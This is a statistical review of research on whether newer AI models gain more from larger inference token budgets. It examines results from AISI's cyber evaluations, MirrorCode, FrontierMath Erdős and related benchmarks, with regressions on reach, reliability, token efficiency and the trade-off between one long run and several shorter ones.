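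The slope column gives the most direct evidence on whether newer models gain more from additional tokens. On the capture-the-flag suite, they clearly do. The correlation of 0.944 means that only about one of the 45 pairs among the ten models is out of order, which would almost never happen by chance. However, this benchmark's data overlap with the March study, so the result adds the least new evidence of any in the table, even though its correlation is the strongest.

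Newer models also tend to gain more from extra budget on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but the evidence is weaker. If release date were unrelated to slope, all 720 possible orderings of the six slopes would be equally likely, and 98 of them would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.6. That is about 14%, too high to rule out chance. By the same calculation, a correlation at least as far from zero as the 0.867 for success at the cap would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence that newer models have higher success at the cap on these two benchmarks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their success rises faster with budget. The two benchmarks are also not independent tests, because one model with an unusual slope could change the order on both.

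On the remaining three benchmarks, release date had little or no correlation with slope. On Humanity's Last Exam, newer models reached higher scores and tended to start improving earlier, but their curves were no steeper, much like the hypothetical "higher model" described earlier. McFadyen and colleagues write in their main text that newer models gain faster after onset on every benchmark except HealthBench, but the correlations for Humanity's Last Exam (0.067) and SWE-Bench Pro (0.200) are too weak to support that claim. The same caution applies to AISI's post, which states without qualification that newer models turn extra compute into larger gains and illustrates the widening gap with invented curves.

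### How far the correlations can be trusted

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the slopes, not their size. It would be 1 whether each new model gained 10 points more per tenfold increase in budget than the one before or only a tenth of a point more. The slopes are also measured in percentage points, so older models' curves may be shallower partly because their scores are near the bottom of the scale.

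Thousands of runs can locate each of the six models' curves quite precisely, but however many runs there are, a trend across generations still has only six data points. Only six of the 15 pairs compare models from the same series. The other nine compare an Anthropic model with an OpenAI model, so they reflect differences between the two companies as well as differences in age. Other developers' models might behave differently.

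FrontierMath also has only twelve tasks, so a single problem that one model always solves late and another never solves could be enough to swap their places in the ranking. Repeating each problem ten times, five in each feedback condition, makes the result for that problem more precise but does not make the twelve problems representative of expert mathematics. The problems are also public, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen them in training. A model that had partly memorized a solution would look more capable even if it used tokens no better.

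The capture-the-flag suite has enough tasks and models to avoid most of these difficulties, but the newest models are running out of hard tasks. Six of its tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours. AISI found that with only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with that cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it. A model that always solves a task with 2.5 million tokens can't do better on it with 50 million. As new models solve more tasks at the lower budget, their slopes on this suite will have to fall.

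### The Last Ones

Three further evaluations use very large budgets and, with some exceptions, compare models under equal limits. AISI has published full curves of success against budget for The Last Ones. Epoch AI's leaderboards for MirrorCode and FrontierMath Erdős give only one score per model, so they can't show which model's success rises more steeply with budget.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, its simulated network attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole scenario in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, came second with an average of 16 steps. AISI later reported that no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million that counted only complete attacks would have given every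 model zero.

The number of runs varied by model and budget.

| Models | Runs up to 10M tokens | Runs up to 100M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | none |

Seven models can be compared at equal budgets up to 100 million tokens, but the two oldest can't, and it is unknown how they would have performed with larger budgets. For four of the seven, the average is based on fewer runs above 10 million tokens than below, so a bend in one of their curves at that point may reflect the change in sample as well as the extra tokens.

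In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview finished the scenario in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. It also said that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models. If both had the same chance of finishing, about 45%, a gap of at least three successes would appear about 26% of the time. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts, so the two checkpoints can't be ranked either.

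The published results also differ on whether Mythos Preview levels off within 100 million tokens. In AISI's first evaluation, it was still improving at that cap. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, which used the newer checkpoint and five runs per model, it levelled off before the cap. The newer checkpoint may have had less room to improve, or the small samples may explain the difference. Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but the three models released between it and Mythos Preview were still improving, so the order in which models level off on The Last Ones does not follow their release dates.

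### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, developed by METR and Epoch AI, tests AI agents on long software projects with budgets far larger than AISI's. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported preliminary results in April. The agent must write a program that exactly reproduces an existing program's output on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which are hidden from it. It can run the existing program and read its documentation, but cannot see its source code. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), which introduced the full benchmark in June, estimates that the hardest of the 25 programs would take a human engineer weeks to months.

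Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch considers near-perfect, although its rule requires passing every test. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

For its leaderboard, Epoch AI gives every model the same limits of 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, though a slow model may run out of time before it has used its tokens. The token limit is 200 times AISI's cap for capture-the-flag tasks. Each model attempts 15 programs in two programming languages, three times each, and gets one score, the share of attempts that pass every test. According to The Decoder's report on the release, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led with 56%,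 and every model failed the most complex tasks. These scores show which model gets furthest with a very large budget, but not how much each gained from the last billion tokens.

Scores in MirrorCode's paper are not comparable with those on the leaderboard. The paper covers all 25 programs, allows 1 billion tokens on all but the largest and sets no time limit. The leaderboard's seven-day limit alone would have ended the 19-day run before it was half over. Comparing an older model's score from the paper with a newer model's score from the leaderboard would mix the effect of budget with the effect of model generation.

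AISI cites MirrorCode in support of its own findings, saying that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. This is consistent with newer models working productively for longer, but confirming it would require older models' scores over the same range of tokens, which AISI does not discuss when citing MirrorCode. Training data may also play a part, since the models have probably seen the original open-source programs. Epoch checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they did remember. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

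### FrontierMath Erdős

A more recent comparison, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. None of them is among the twelve FrontierMath problems in AISI's study. An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

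Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same $300 limit, but Astra's prices are about twice as high. With a similar mix of input and output, Astra therefore gets about half as many tokens, so a larger token allowance can't explain its lead over Sol.

OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the software charged its tokens at Sol's rates. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and removed a third solution, which had cost $405. They could not correct for how the error may have changed Astra's behaviour. Astra could check its remaining budget, and the tool showed about $140 left when it had already spent $300.

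Astra's lead over the other four models is much more likely to reflect a real difference in ability than luck, at least on the two conjectures it solved. Its two successes out of 68, against none for the others, are weak evidence on their own, because if all five models were equally able, the same model would get both successes about one time in five. But when Epoch ran Astra again on those two conjectures, it solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, for less than $300 per solution. The other four models each tried both conjectures once and failed both times.

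Whether Astra also gains more from a larger budget is a separate question. It solved three more conjectures in the additional attempts, some of which used larger budgets and different agent settings.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All four of these solutions cost more than $300, so Astra's success continued to rise beyond the benchmark's limit. Increasing the number of solved conjectures from two to five raised the total cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000, and another 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures solved none of them. Because Astra received both larger budgets and more attempts, the results don't show how much each contributed.

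Epoch made these extra attempts only with Astra. The other models' attempts stopped at $300, and a model that scored zero may still have made a lot of progress. For example, it may have found a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case from another Erdős problem, in which an 18-page proof grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. An older model might therefore solve nothing at $300 and several conjectures at $1,000, or it might solve nothing at either budget.

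A fair test would give the older models the same larger budgets and the same number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom hope future work will measure how the number of solutions grows with budget and attempts, but fewer usable problems remain. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), humans or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. None of the models Epoch had tested by then could have learned those solutions in training, since their knowledge cutoffs were in June 2026 or earlier. Later models might have, so a comparison that includes them would have to leave those problems out.

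## Harder tasks, steadier success or fewer tokens

A success curve averages over tasks, so two models with the same scores may have different abilities. In this invented example, each model attempts each of ten tasks ten times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs on each of tasks 1 to 5 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Successful runs on each of tasks 6 to 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
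| Reach (share of tasks with at least two successful runs) | 50% | 100% |
| Reliability (success rate on the tasks within reach) | 100% | 50% |

Average success is roughly reach multiplied by reliability. Someone who can recognise a correct result and rerun the agent would prefer Model B, which can eventually solve every task. Someone who must act on the first result, and whose work looks like tasks 1 to 5, would prefer Model A.

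A newer model may also solve the same tasks equally often but with fewer tokens. If both models finish well before the cap, that improvement doesn't change the final score. McFadyen and colleagues measured reach, reliability and token efficiency separately to find out which improves from one generation to the next.

### Three regressions

For each model and task, they recorded whether at least two runs succeeded, what share of runs succeeded, and the median number of output tokens in the successful runs. Requiring two successes keeps a single lucky run from counting as reach. They pooled the runs with and without feedback, which gives ten runs per task on the five non-cyber benchmarks. The capture-the-flag suite has five runs per task. They left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. HealthBench awards partial marks, so they set the threshold for success at a score of 0.38.

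They then fitted one regression per benchmark for each measure. The equation for reach is

$$u_{m,t} = \alpha + \left(\beta_{\text{gen}} + \beta_{\text{int}}\, q_{m,t}\right) g_m + \beta_{\text{pass}}\, q_{m,t} + \varepsilon_{m,t}$$

Here $u_{m,t}$ is 1 if model $m$ reaches task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The model's release date is $g_m$, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are 1 apart. The task's easiness is $q_{m,t}$, the median success rate of the other models on it. Model $m$ is excluded so that its own successes don't appear on both sides of the equation.

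The chance that a model reaches a task depends on how new the model is and how easy the task is. The interaction term, $\beta_{\text{int}}$, lets the advantage of newer models differ between easy and hard tasks. The baseline is $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon$ is what the equation doesn't explain. Because $g$ and $q$ are both measured from their averages, $\beta_{\text{gen}}$ is the difference between the newest and oldest model on a task of average difficulty.

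On the capture-the-flag suite, $\beta_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.488. This means the newest model, Mythos Preview, is an estimated 49 percentage points more likely to reach an average task than the oldest, o3, which came out a year earlier. The estimate comes from a straight line fitted through all ten models, so the actual gap between these two may be larger or smaller.

The reliability equation has the same form, but it predicts the success rate and covers only tasks within a model's reach. The efficiency equation covers the same tasks, predicts the base-10 logarithm of output tokens, and gives each task its own baseline because some tasks take more tokens whichever model solves them. The coefficient for capture-the-flag tasks is −0.599, so the newest model needs about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest ($10^{-0.599} \approx 0.25$).

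### What improved on each benchmark

The table translates $\beta_{\text{gen}}$ in this way for all six benchmarks. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Newest model's output tokens as a share of the oldest's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag suite | +48.8 | +21.8 | 25% |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | 68%* |
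| Terminal-Bench | +24.8 | +14.6 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | 107%* |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | +0.9* | 51% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | 81% |

Newer models can solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, succeed more reliably on five and use fewer tokens on four. The estimated reduction in tokens on FrontierMath is almost the same as on Terminal-Bench, but it is based on only twelve problems and could easily be due to chance. Humanity's Last Exam shows little sign of any reduction.

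SWE-Bench Pro had little room for improvement in reach, because all six models reach 71 of its 100 tasks. The HealthBench result is the least convincing. Its threshold for success is a score of 0.38, so a response that improves from 0.37 to 0.39 becomes a success, while one that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 changes nothing. The model that marks the responses is also imprecise. When McFadyen and colleagues compared its marks with scores on which two stronger models roughly agreed, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.24, which is large relative to the threshold.

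The significance tests for reach and reliability treat tasks as the sample, so a low p-value suggests that the same models would show the same difference on other, similar tasks. It is much weaker evidence that other models would, and on five of the benchmarks the trend rests on six models from two companies.

### Whether the gains are larger on harder tasks

The interaction term, which measures how the advantage of newer models varies with difficulty, is −0.760 for reach on the capture-the-flag suite. If the other models' median success rate on a task is 30 points below average, the newest model's advantage is 0.488 + 0.760 × 0.3, or about 72 points. If their median is 30 points above average, the advantage is about 26 points.

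This pattern is statistically significant for reach on the capture-the-flag suite, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. It is weak on SWE-Bench Pro and absent on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues also name the first three benchmarks for reliability, but the Terminal-Bench coefficient is not significant. On HealthBench, reliability improved slightly more on the easier tasks.

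Some of this concentration is unavoidable because older models already solve most of the easy tasks. For example, a benchmark might have 50 easy and 50 hard tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model reaches | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Newer model reaches | 49 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Gain in points | 8 | 40 |
| Share of the older model's missing tasks that the newer one reaches | 80% | 50% |

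The newer model improved mostly on hard tasks when improvement is measured in points, as it is in the regression. As a share of the improvement still possible, its gains were larger on easy tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues also plot each task's difficulty against the release date of the first model to reach it. The tasks that newer models were first to reach tend to be harder, partly because difficulty is defined by how often the tested models succeed. If none of the four oldest models reaches a task, each of them succeeded in at most one run out of ten. The median success rate across all six models then can't exceed 10%, so the task counts as very hard however well the two newest models do.

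Human working time avoids this circularity because it doesn't depend on which models took the test. AISI uses it to estimate time horizons on cyber tasks, and in those estimates the strongest recent models succeed on longer tasks than weaker models do, at both small and large budgets. This is good evidence that newer models succeed on harder cyber tasks. For mathematics and command-line work, the regressions support a weaker claim, that newer models improved most on the tasks other models often failed.

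### Comparing models that solve different tasks

A model that never solves a task has no token count for solving it, so efficiency can be measured only on tasks the model solves at least once. Reliability is measured on the same tasks, because failures on the others already lower the model's reach score. The problem is that each model is then judged on a different set of tasks.

Suppose an older model solves ten easy tasks with 100,000 output tokens each. Its successor solves them with 50,000 each and also solves ten hard tasks with 1 million each. The successor uses half as many tokens on the tasks both models solve, yet it averages 525,000 tokens per solved task, more than five times the older model's average. The regression reduces this bias by accounting for difficulty and giving each task its own baseline, but it may not remove it entirely.

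As a check, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the efficiency analysis using only tasks that every model reached. Asterisks again mark results that are not significant.

| Benchmark | Tasks every model reached | Newest model's tokens, all tasks within reach | Newest model's tokens, shared tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag suite | 27 of 71 | 25% | 40% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50 of 86 | 67% | 61% |
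| SWE-Bench Pro | 71 of 100 | 81% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39 of 100 | 107%* | 93%* |
| HealthBench | 22 of 100 | 51% | 63% |

FrontierMath had only four shared problems, too few for the analysis. The conclusions held on the other benchmarks. All four significant savings remained, so the savings don't come from comparing different tasks.

The capture-the-flag saving did shrink. The 27 shared tasks are the easiest in the suite, so newer models may save more tokens on harder ones. The interaction term for efficiency, +0.766, is consistent with this. Under the equation, the newest model needs about 15% of the oldest model's tokens on a task 30 points harder than average and about 43% on one 30 points easier. The paper's appendix describes a positive coefficient as a larger saving on easier tasks, but that reverses the sign. The evidence is weak either way, because the shared tasks all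 have the same difficulty score and so can't test the interaction, and because the corresponding estimates on other benchmarks changed considerably when the set of tasks changed.

There is no similar check for reliability, although the same bias applies. Suppose an older model succeeds 90% of the time on 50 tasks, and a newer one succeeds 98% of the time on those and 50% of the time on 30 harder ones. The newer model appears less reliable, averaging 80%, because its average includes the harder tasks. This bias would understate improvement, so it can't explain why measured reliability rose on five benchmarks.

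The two-success rule also distorts measured reliability. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in ten runs. If it does, its measured success rate is at least 20%, twice the true rate. Otherwise, the task is left out of the reliability calculation. Models with many such tasks therefore look more reliable than they are.

Reach is also hard to separate from reliability. If a newer model raises the true success rate on each of 100 tasks from 10% to 50%, then with ten runs per task the older model would reach about 26 tasks and the newer one about 99. The regression would count about 73 tasks as newly reached, even though the older model could already solve all of them sometimes. With 100 runs per task, both models would reach almost all the tasks, and the regression would count the same improvement as reliability. Some of the gain in reach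 on these benchmarks may therefore be steadier success on tasks that older models could already solve occasionally.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also finds that reliability matters more than token use, in this case on mathematical programming problems. The paper compares the tokens a model generates per correct answer with the solving times of the five fastest humans. For most models, a problem that takes those humans ten times as long takes fewer than ten times as many tokens. The visible limit is the models' success rate, which falls to 50% on problems that take strong solvers only a few hours. The paper doesn't compare generations, and it measures token use only on problems where a model is already moderately reliable, so it may leave out problems that would need an enormous number of tokens.

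### How much the token savings explain

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that reach and reliability account for most of the improvement between generations, and token efficiency for less. A rough calculation for Terminal-Bench supports this. The newest model needs 67% of the oldest model's output tokens, so its token budget goes about 1.5 times as far. Near the cap, average success rises by about 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a factor of 1.5 is about 0.17 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. The saving therefore adds about 1.5 points, compared with gains of 25 points in reach and 15 in reliability.

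The calculation assumes that total tokens fall in proportion to output tokens and that the model would save as much on tasks it hasn't yet solved. But even if the true effect were several times larger, it would explain only a small part of the improvement. Token savings matter more at small budgets, where many runs that would eventually succeed are still unfinished.

Solving harder tasks doesn't prove that newer models make better use of extra compute, because the regressions have no term for the token budget. Any task solved within the cap counts the same, whether it took 100,000 tokens or 20 million. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest capture-the-flag tasks with 2.5 million tokens, so at least some of its success on harder tasks doesn't depend on a large budget. Repeating the regressions at several smaller budgets would show how much of the newer models' advantage on harder tasks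 does.

### Tasks on which newer models do worse

An average gain can hide losses on some tasks. Suppose a new model's success rate rises by 40 points on 50 tasks, stays the same on 30 and falls by 25 points on 20. Its average rises by 15 points, but a customer whose work resembles the last 20 tasks would be better off with the old model. The regressions would reveal these losses only if they were related to task difficulty.

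In a footnote to its summer post, AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. It describes the work as forthcoming and gives neither data nor a definition of "worse".

Without those details, the figure is hard to interpret, because chance alone can produce a similar one. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task and make five runs, the newer one will record fewer successes about 38% of the time. Even if the newer model's true success rate is 70% and the older one's is 60%, the newer one will look worse on about a quarter of such tasks. Tasks that both models always or never solve produce ties, which lower the overall share of tasks where the newer model looks worse. A raw count of 10 to 30% could therefore occur without any real losses. A drop from ten successes in ten runs to two in ten would be much better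 evidence of a loss, since chance would rarely cause it on any given task.

AISI also announced a fuller paper on how scaling curves break down by task. This is probably *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, since two of its four authors also worked on the June study. It finds that successful runs at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so success on a single task rises over a fairly narrow range of budgets. The average over many tasks can still rise smoothly because that range differs between tasks. For example, if three tasks need about 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens, average success rises by about 33 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget, even though each task goes from almost never solved to almost always solved within a narrow range. On this account, a larger budget raises the average mainly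 by making more tasks solvable.

According to Jorgensen and colleagues, it is hard to predict from older models' results which additional tasks a new model will solve. But their statistical model could distinguish successive generations from only 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation needs 535 runs with up to 50 million tokens each. A small test may therefore be enough to show that a new model differs from its predecessor, but not which hard tasks it can now solve.

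## One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to use on a task can put them all into one run or split them across ten independent runs of 1 million each, counting the task as solved if any run succeeds. Within a run, the agent may submit one answer or many. The success curves discussed so far describe long single runs. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed those runs as if the budget had been split, and found that newer models gained less from splitting than older ones.

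### Pass@k at a fixed total budget

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds. Evaluators often give each run the full budget, so ten runs cost ten times as much as one. McFadyen and colleagues instead fix the total budget $B$ and allow each run $B/k$ tokens. If they have $n$ recorded runs of a task, usually ten, and $c$ of them succeed within $B/k$ tokens, the estimate is

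$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs drawn at random from the $n$ all fail.

In an invented example, two tasks have ten recorded runs each and a total budget of 10 million tokens. On task A, six runs succeed, after 0.6, 3, 4, 4.5, 7 and 9 million tokens. On task B, all ten succeed, but none before 2.5 million.

| Division of 10M tokens | Task A: runs that succeed in time | Task A: pass@k | Task B: runs that succeed in time | Task B: pass@k |
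|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 10M | 6 of 10 | 60% | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| 2 runs of 5M | 4 of 10 | 67% | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 5 runs of 2M | 1 of 10 | 50% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 10 runs of 1M | 1 of 10 | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Ten short runs solve task A because one of them happens to succeed early, but they never solve task B because it always takes more than 1 million tokens. The 100% score for task A overstates how reliably ten short runs would solve it. With ten recorded runs, pass@10 on a single task can only be 0% or 100%, and if the true success rate of a short run is 10%, ten new runs would all fail about a third of the time. Pass@10 is informative only when averaged over many tasks.

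### Ten short runs against one long run

The table compares one run at each benchmark's full token cap with ten runs that split the same total between them. The scores are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Gain in points | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 | about 219,000 |
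| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 | 5M to 10M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 | 9M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 | 23M to 30M |

Splitting the budget across several runs helps even at small budgets on the two benchmarks where the model only has to answer a question. On the other three, each new run has to explore the problem and rebuild its working files from scratch, so ten runs overtake one only near the cap. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) also found an advantage for one long attempt, though at a smaller scale and with a different way of combining attempts. It gave a small open model between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens per science question, and refining one answer beat a vote among parallel answers by 6.6 to 8.9 points.

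The imprecise marking on HealthBench probably inflates its gain. The marking model scored 17% of the checked submissions more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out in the average, but pass@10 depends on the highest of ten marks, which tends to be one with an upward error. If the errors were independent, ten responses that each deserved 0.2 less than the passing score would still produce at least one pass about 84% of the time. Errors on the same conversation tend to be correlated, which makes the real inflation smaller. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since the marking model accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

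On all five benchmarks, the gain from splitting tends to be smaller for newer models. The rank correlation between release date and gain is −0.73 on Terminal-Bench, −0.60 on FrontierMath, −0.47 on both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro. Chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as the Terminal-Bench one about 6% of the time. The other four are weaker evidence, and all five come from the same six models.

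Part of the trend is a ceiling effect. Newer models usually solve more tasks in one long run, so extra runs can add less. This explanation fits HealthBench least well, because newer models score only slightly higher there.

Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored lower on FrontierMath with ten runs of 1 million tokens than with one run of 10 million, and Opus 4.6 also did so on Terminal-Bench. Lack of room for improvement can't explain these losses, because it can only shrink a gain to zero. A loss can happen only if a model solves some task in its long runs but never within the first million tokens of any of them, as on task B. So part of these models' scores comes from the length of the run. On FrontierMath, however, one such problem out of twelve could account for a model's entire loss.

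### Budgets large enough to divide

For recent agents too, one long run eventually stops being a better use of compute than many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 100 million tokens per run on fourteen open-ended problems. These problems have no single correct answer, but some solutions are better than others, such as a tighter packing of shapes or a faster program. They rated the best solution found at each token budget on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

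Independent attempts give a baseline for judging one long run. If one set has $n$ attempts and another has $m$, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first set contains the best one are $n$ to $m$. Ten times as many attempts therefore win at odds of 10 to 1, a gain of 400 Elo points. Continuing a run is better than starting new ones only while it gains more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents exceeded that rate at smaller budgets, but with all the problems pooled, every agent was below it at the largest budgets.

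On one packing problem, the Kimi K2.7 model fell below the yardstick at 38 million tokens. Three runs sharing 100 million tokens beat one run of 100 million by 264 points (winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten runs of 10 million by 355 points (about 89%). Liu and colleagues say their rule predicts three runs. The rule divides the total budget by the crossover budget, here 38 million, and rounds down, but 100 divided by 38 is 2.6, which rounds down to two. The experiment is good evidence that a moderate split can beat both extremes, but weaker evidence that the rule finds the right split.

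Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, also got the best results between the two extremes. They ran 100 agents on a model with 27 billion parameters. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. Neither study compares model generations, so the budget at which a long run stops improving results may or may not be higher for newer models.

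### Repeated submissions

An agent can also retry within a run, keeping everything it has learned so far. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the share of solved tasks rises between the first submission and the last one that increases it. The table gives this gain with and without feedback on whether each submission was correct, along with its rank correlation with release date.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Correlation without feedback | Correlation with feedback |
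|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | +0.33 | +0.20 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | −0.28 | +0.20 |

Retries helped on every benchmark, even without feedback. Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, agents got 90% of the gain within three or four submissions, and most of those still failing then kept repeating the same answer. Reaching 90% took 12 or 13 submissions on Humanity's Last Exam. On Terminal-Bench, it took 5 with feedback and 14 without.

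The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam is also the hardest to reproduce in practice. An agent told that its answer is wrong can try another, but someone has to know the right answer to give that feedback. McFadyen and colleagues consider this kind of feedback most realistic where a program can check the work, as with formal proofs or code with tests.

Some of the correlations with release date are positive and others are negative, and none is strong enough to rule out chance. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models gain less from retries on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench because they solve more tasks on their first submission.

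Newer models therefore gain more from extra compute most clearly when the tokens go into one long run. When the tokens are split across independent runs, older models tend to gain more, and for repeated submissions there is no clear trend. Newer models gain less from retries partly because they succeed more often on the first attempt, which leaves fewer failures to fix.

### Without a way to check the answer

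Because all these scores accept a correct answer at any point in any run, they overstate what a user who can't check the answers would get. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* separates the two steps:

$$P(\text{correct submission}) = P(\text{some candidate is correct}) \times P(\text{it is chosen} \mid \text{some candidate is correct})$$

Pass@k measures only the first factor. In the paper's programming test, five low-cost models each wrote three candidate programs for 100 problems. At least one candidate was correct in 457 of the 500 cases. When the models then had to read their own candidates and pick one, they submitted a correct program in only 376 cases. Much of the loss came from runs in which the model returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those runs raised the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most public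 examples raised it to 453, close to the maximum of 457.

Math problems come with no such examples to test answers against. Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer for 38 of 60 problems but submitted a correct answer for only 30, one fewer than when it answered once. Agents can also do worse when they review their own work. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped after every two steps to criticise its progress, it completed 55 of 160 app-based tasks instead of 78, even with four times the token allowance.

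The same loss occurs within a single run. On HealthBench, agents without feedback often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, they kept a correct answer once they had it, so judging them by their last submission does not lower their score. McFadyen and colleagues report that their findings on serial and parallel attempts did not change when they scored only the first or last submission, so the comparison between generations is more reliable than the absolute scores. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best submission recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

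### Scaffolds and settings that favour one generation

Giving every model the same scaffold makes a comparison fair in one sense, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others. In a note on its time-horizon measurements, METR (2026) tested whether models perform worse in its general-purpose scaffolds than in the products their developers build. It ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of action and result. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and executes the best.

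Neither product was clearly better. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, so it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed in a preliminary measurement. In this test, Opus 4.5, a recent model at the time, gained little from four times the token budget.

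A footnote in the same note reports that, in preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. McFadyen and colleagues used a ReAct-style scaffold for every model, including GPT-5, one of the two oldest they tested. If METR's result also holds on the benchmarks in that study, the common scaffold understates GPT-5's capability and makes progress since GPT-5 look larger than it is.

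The effect also depends on what the evaluator scores. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, the choice of commercial scaffold changed how many spreadsheets met the overall quality standard but had little effect on whether the numbers were right.

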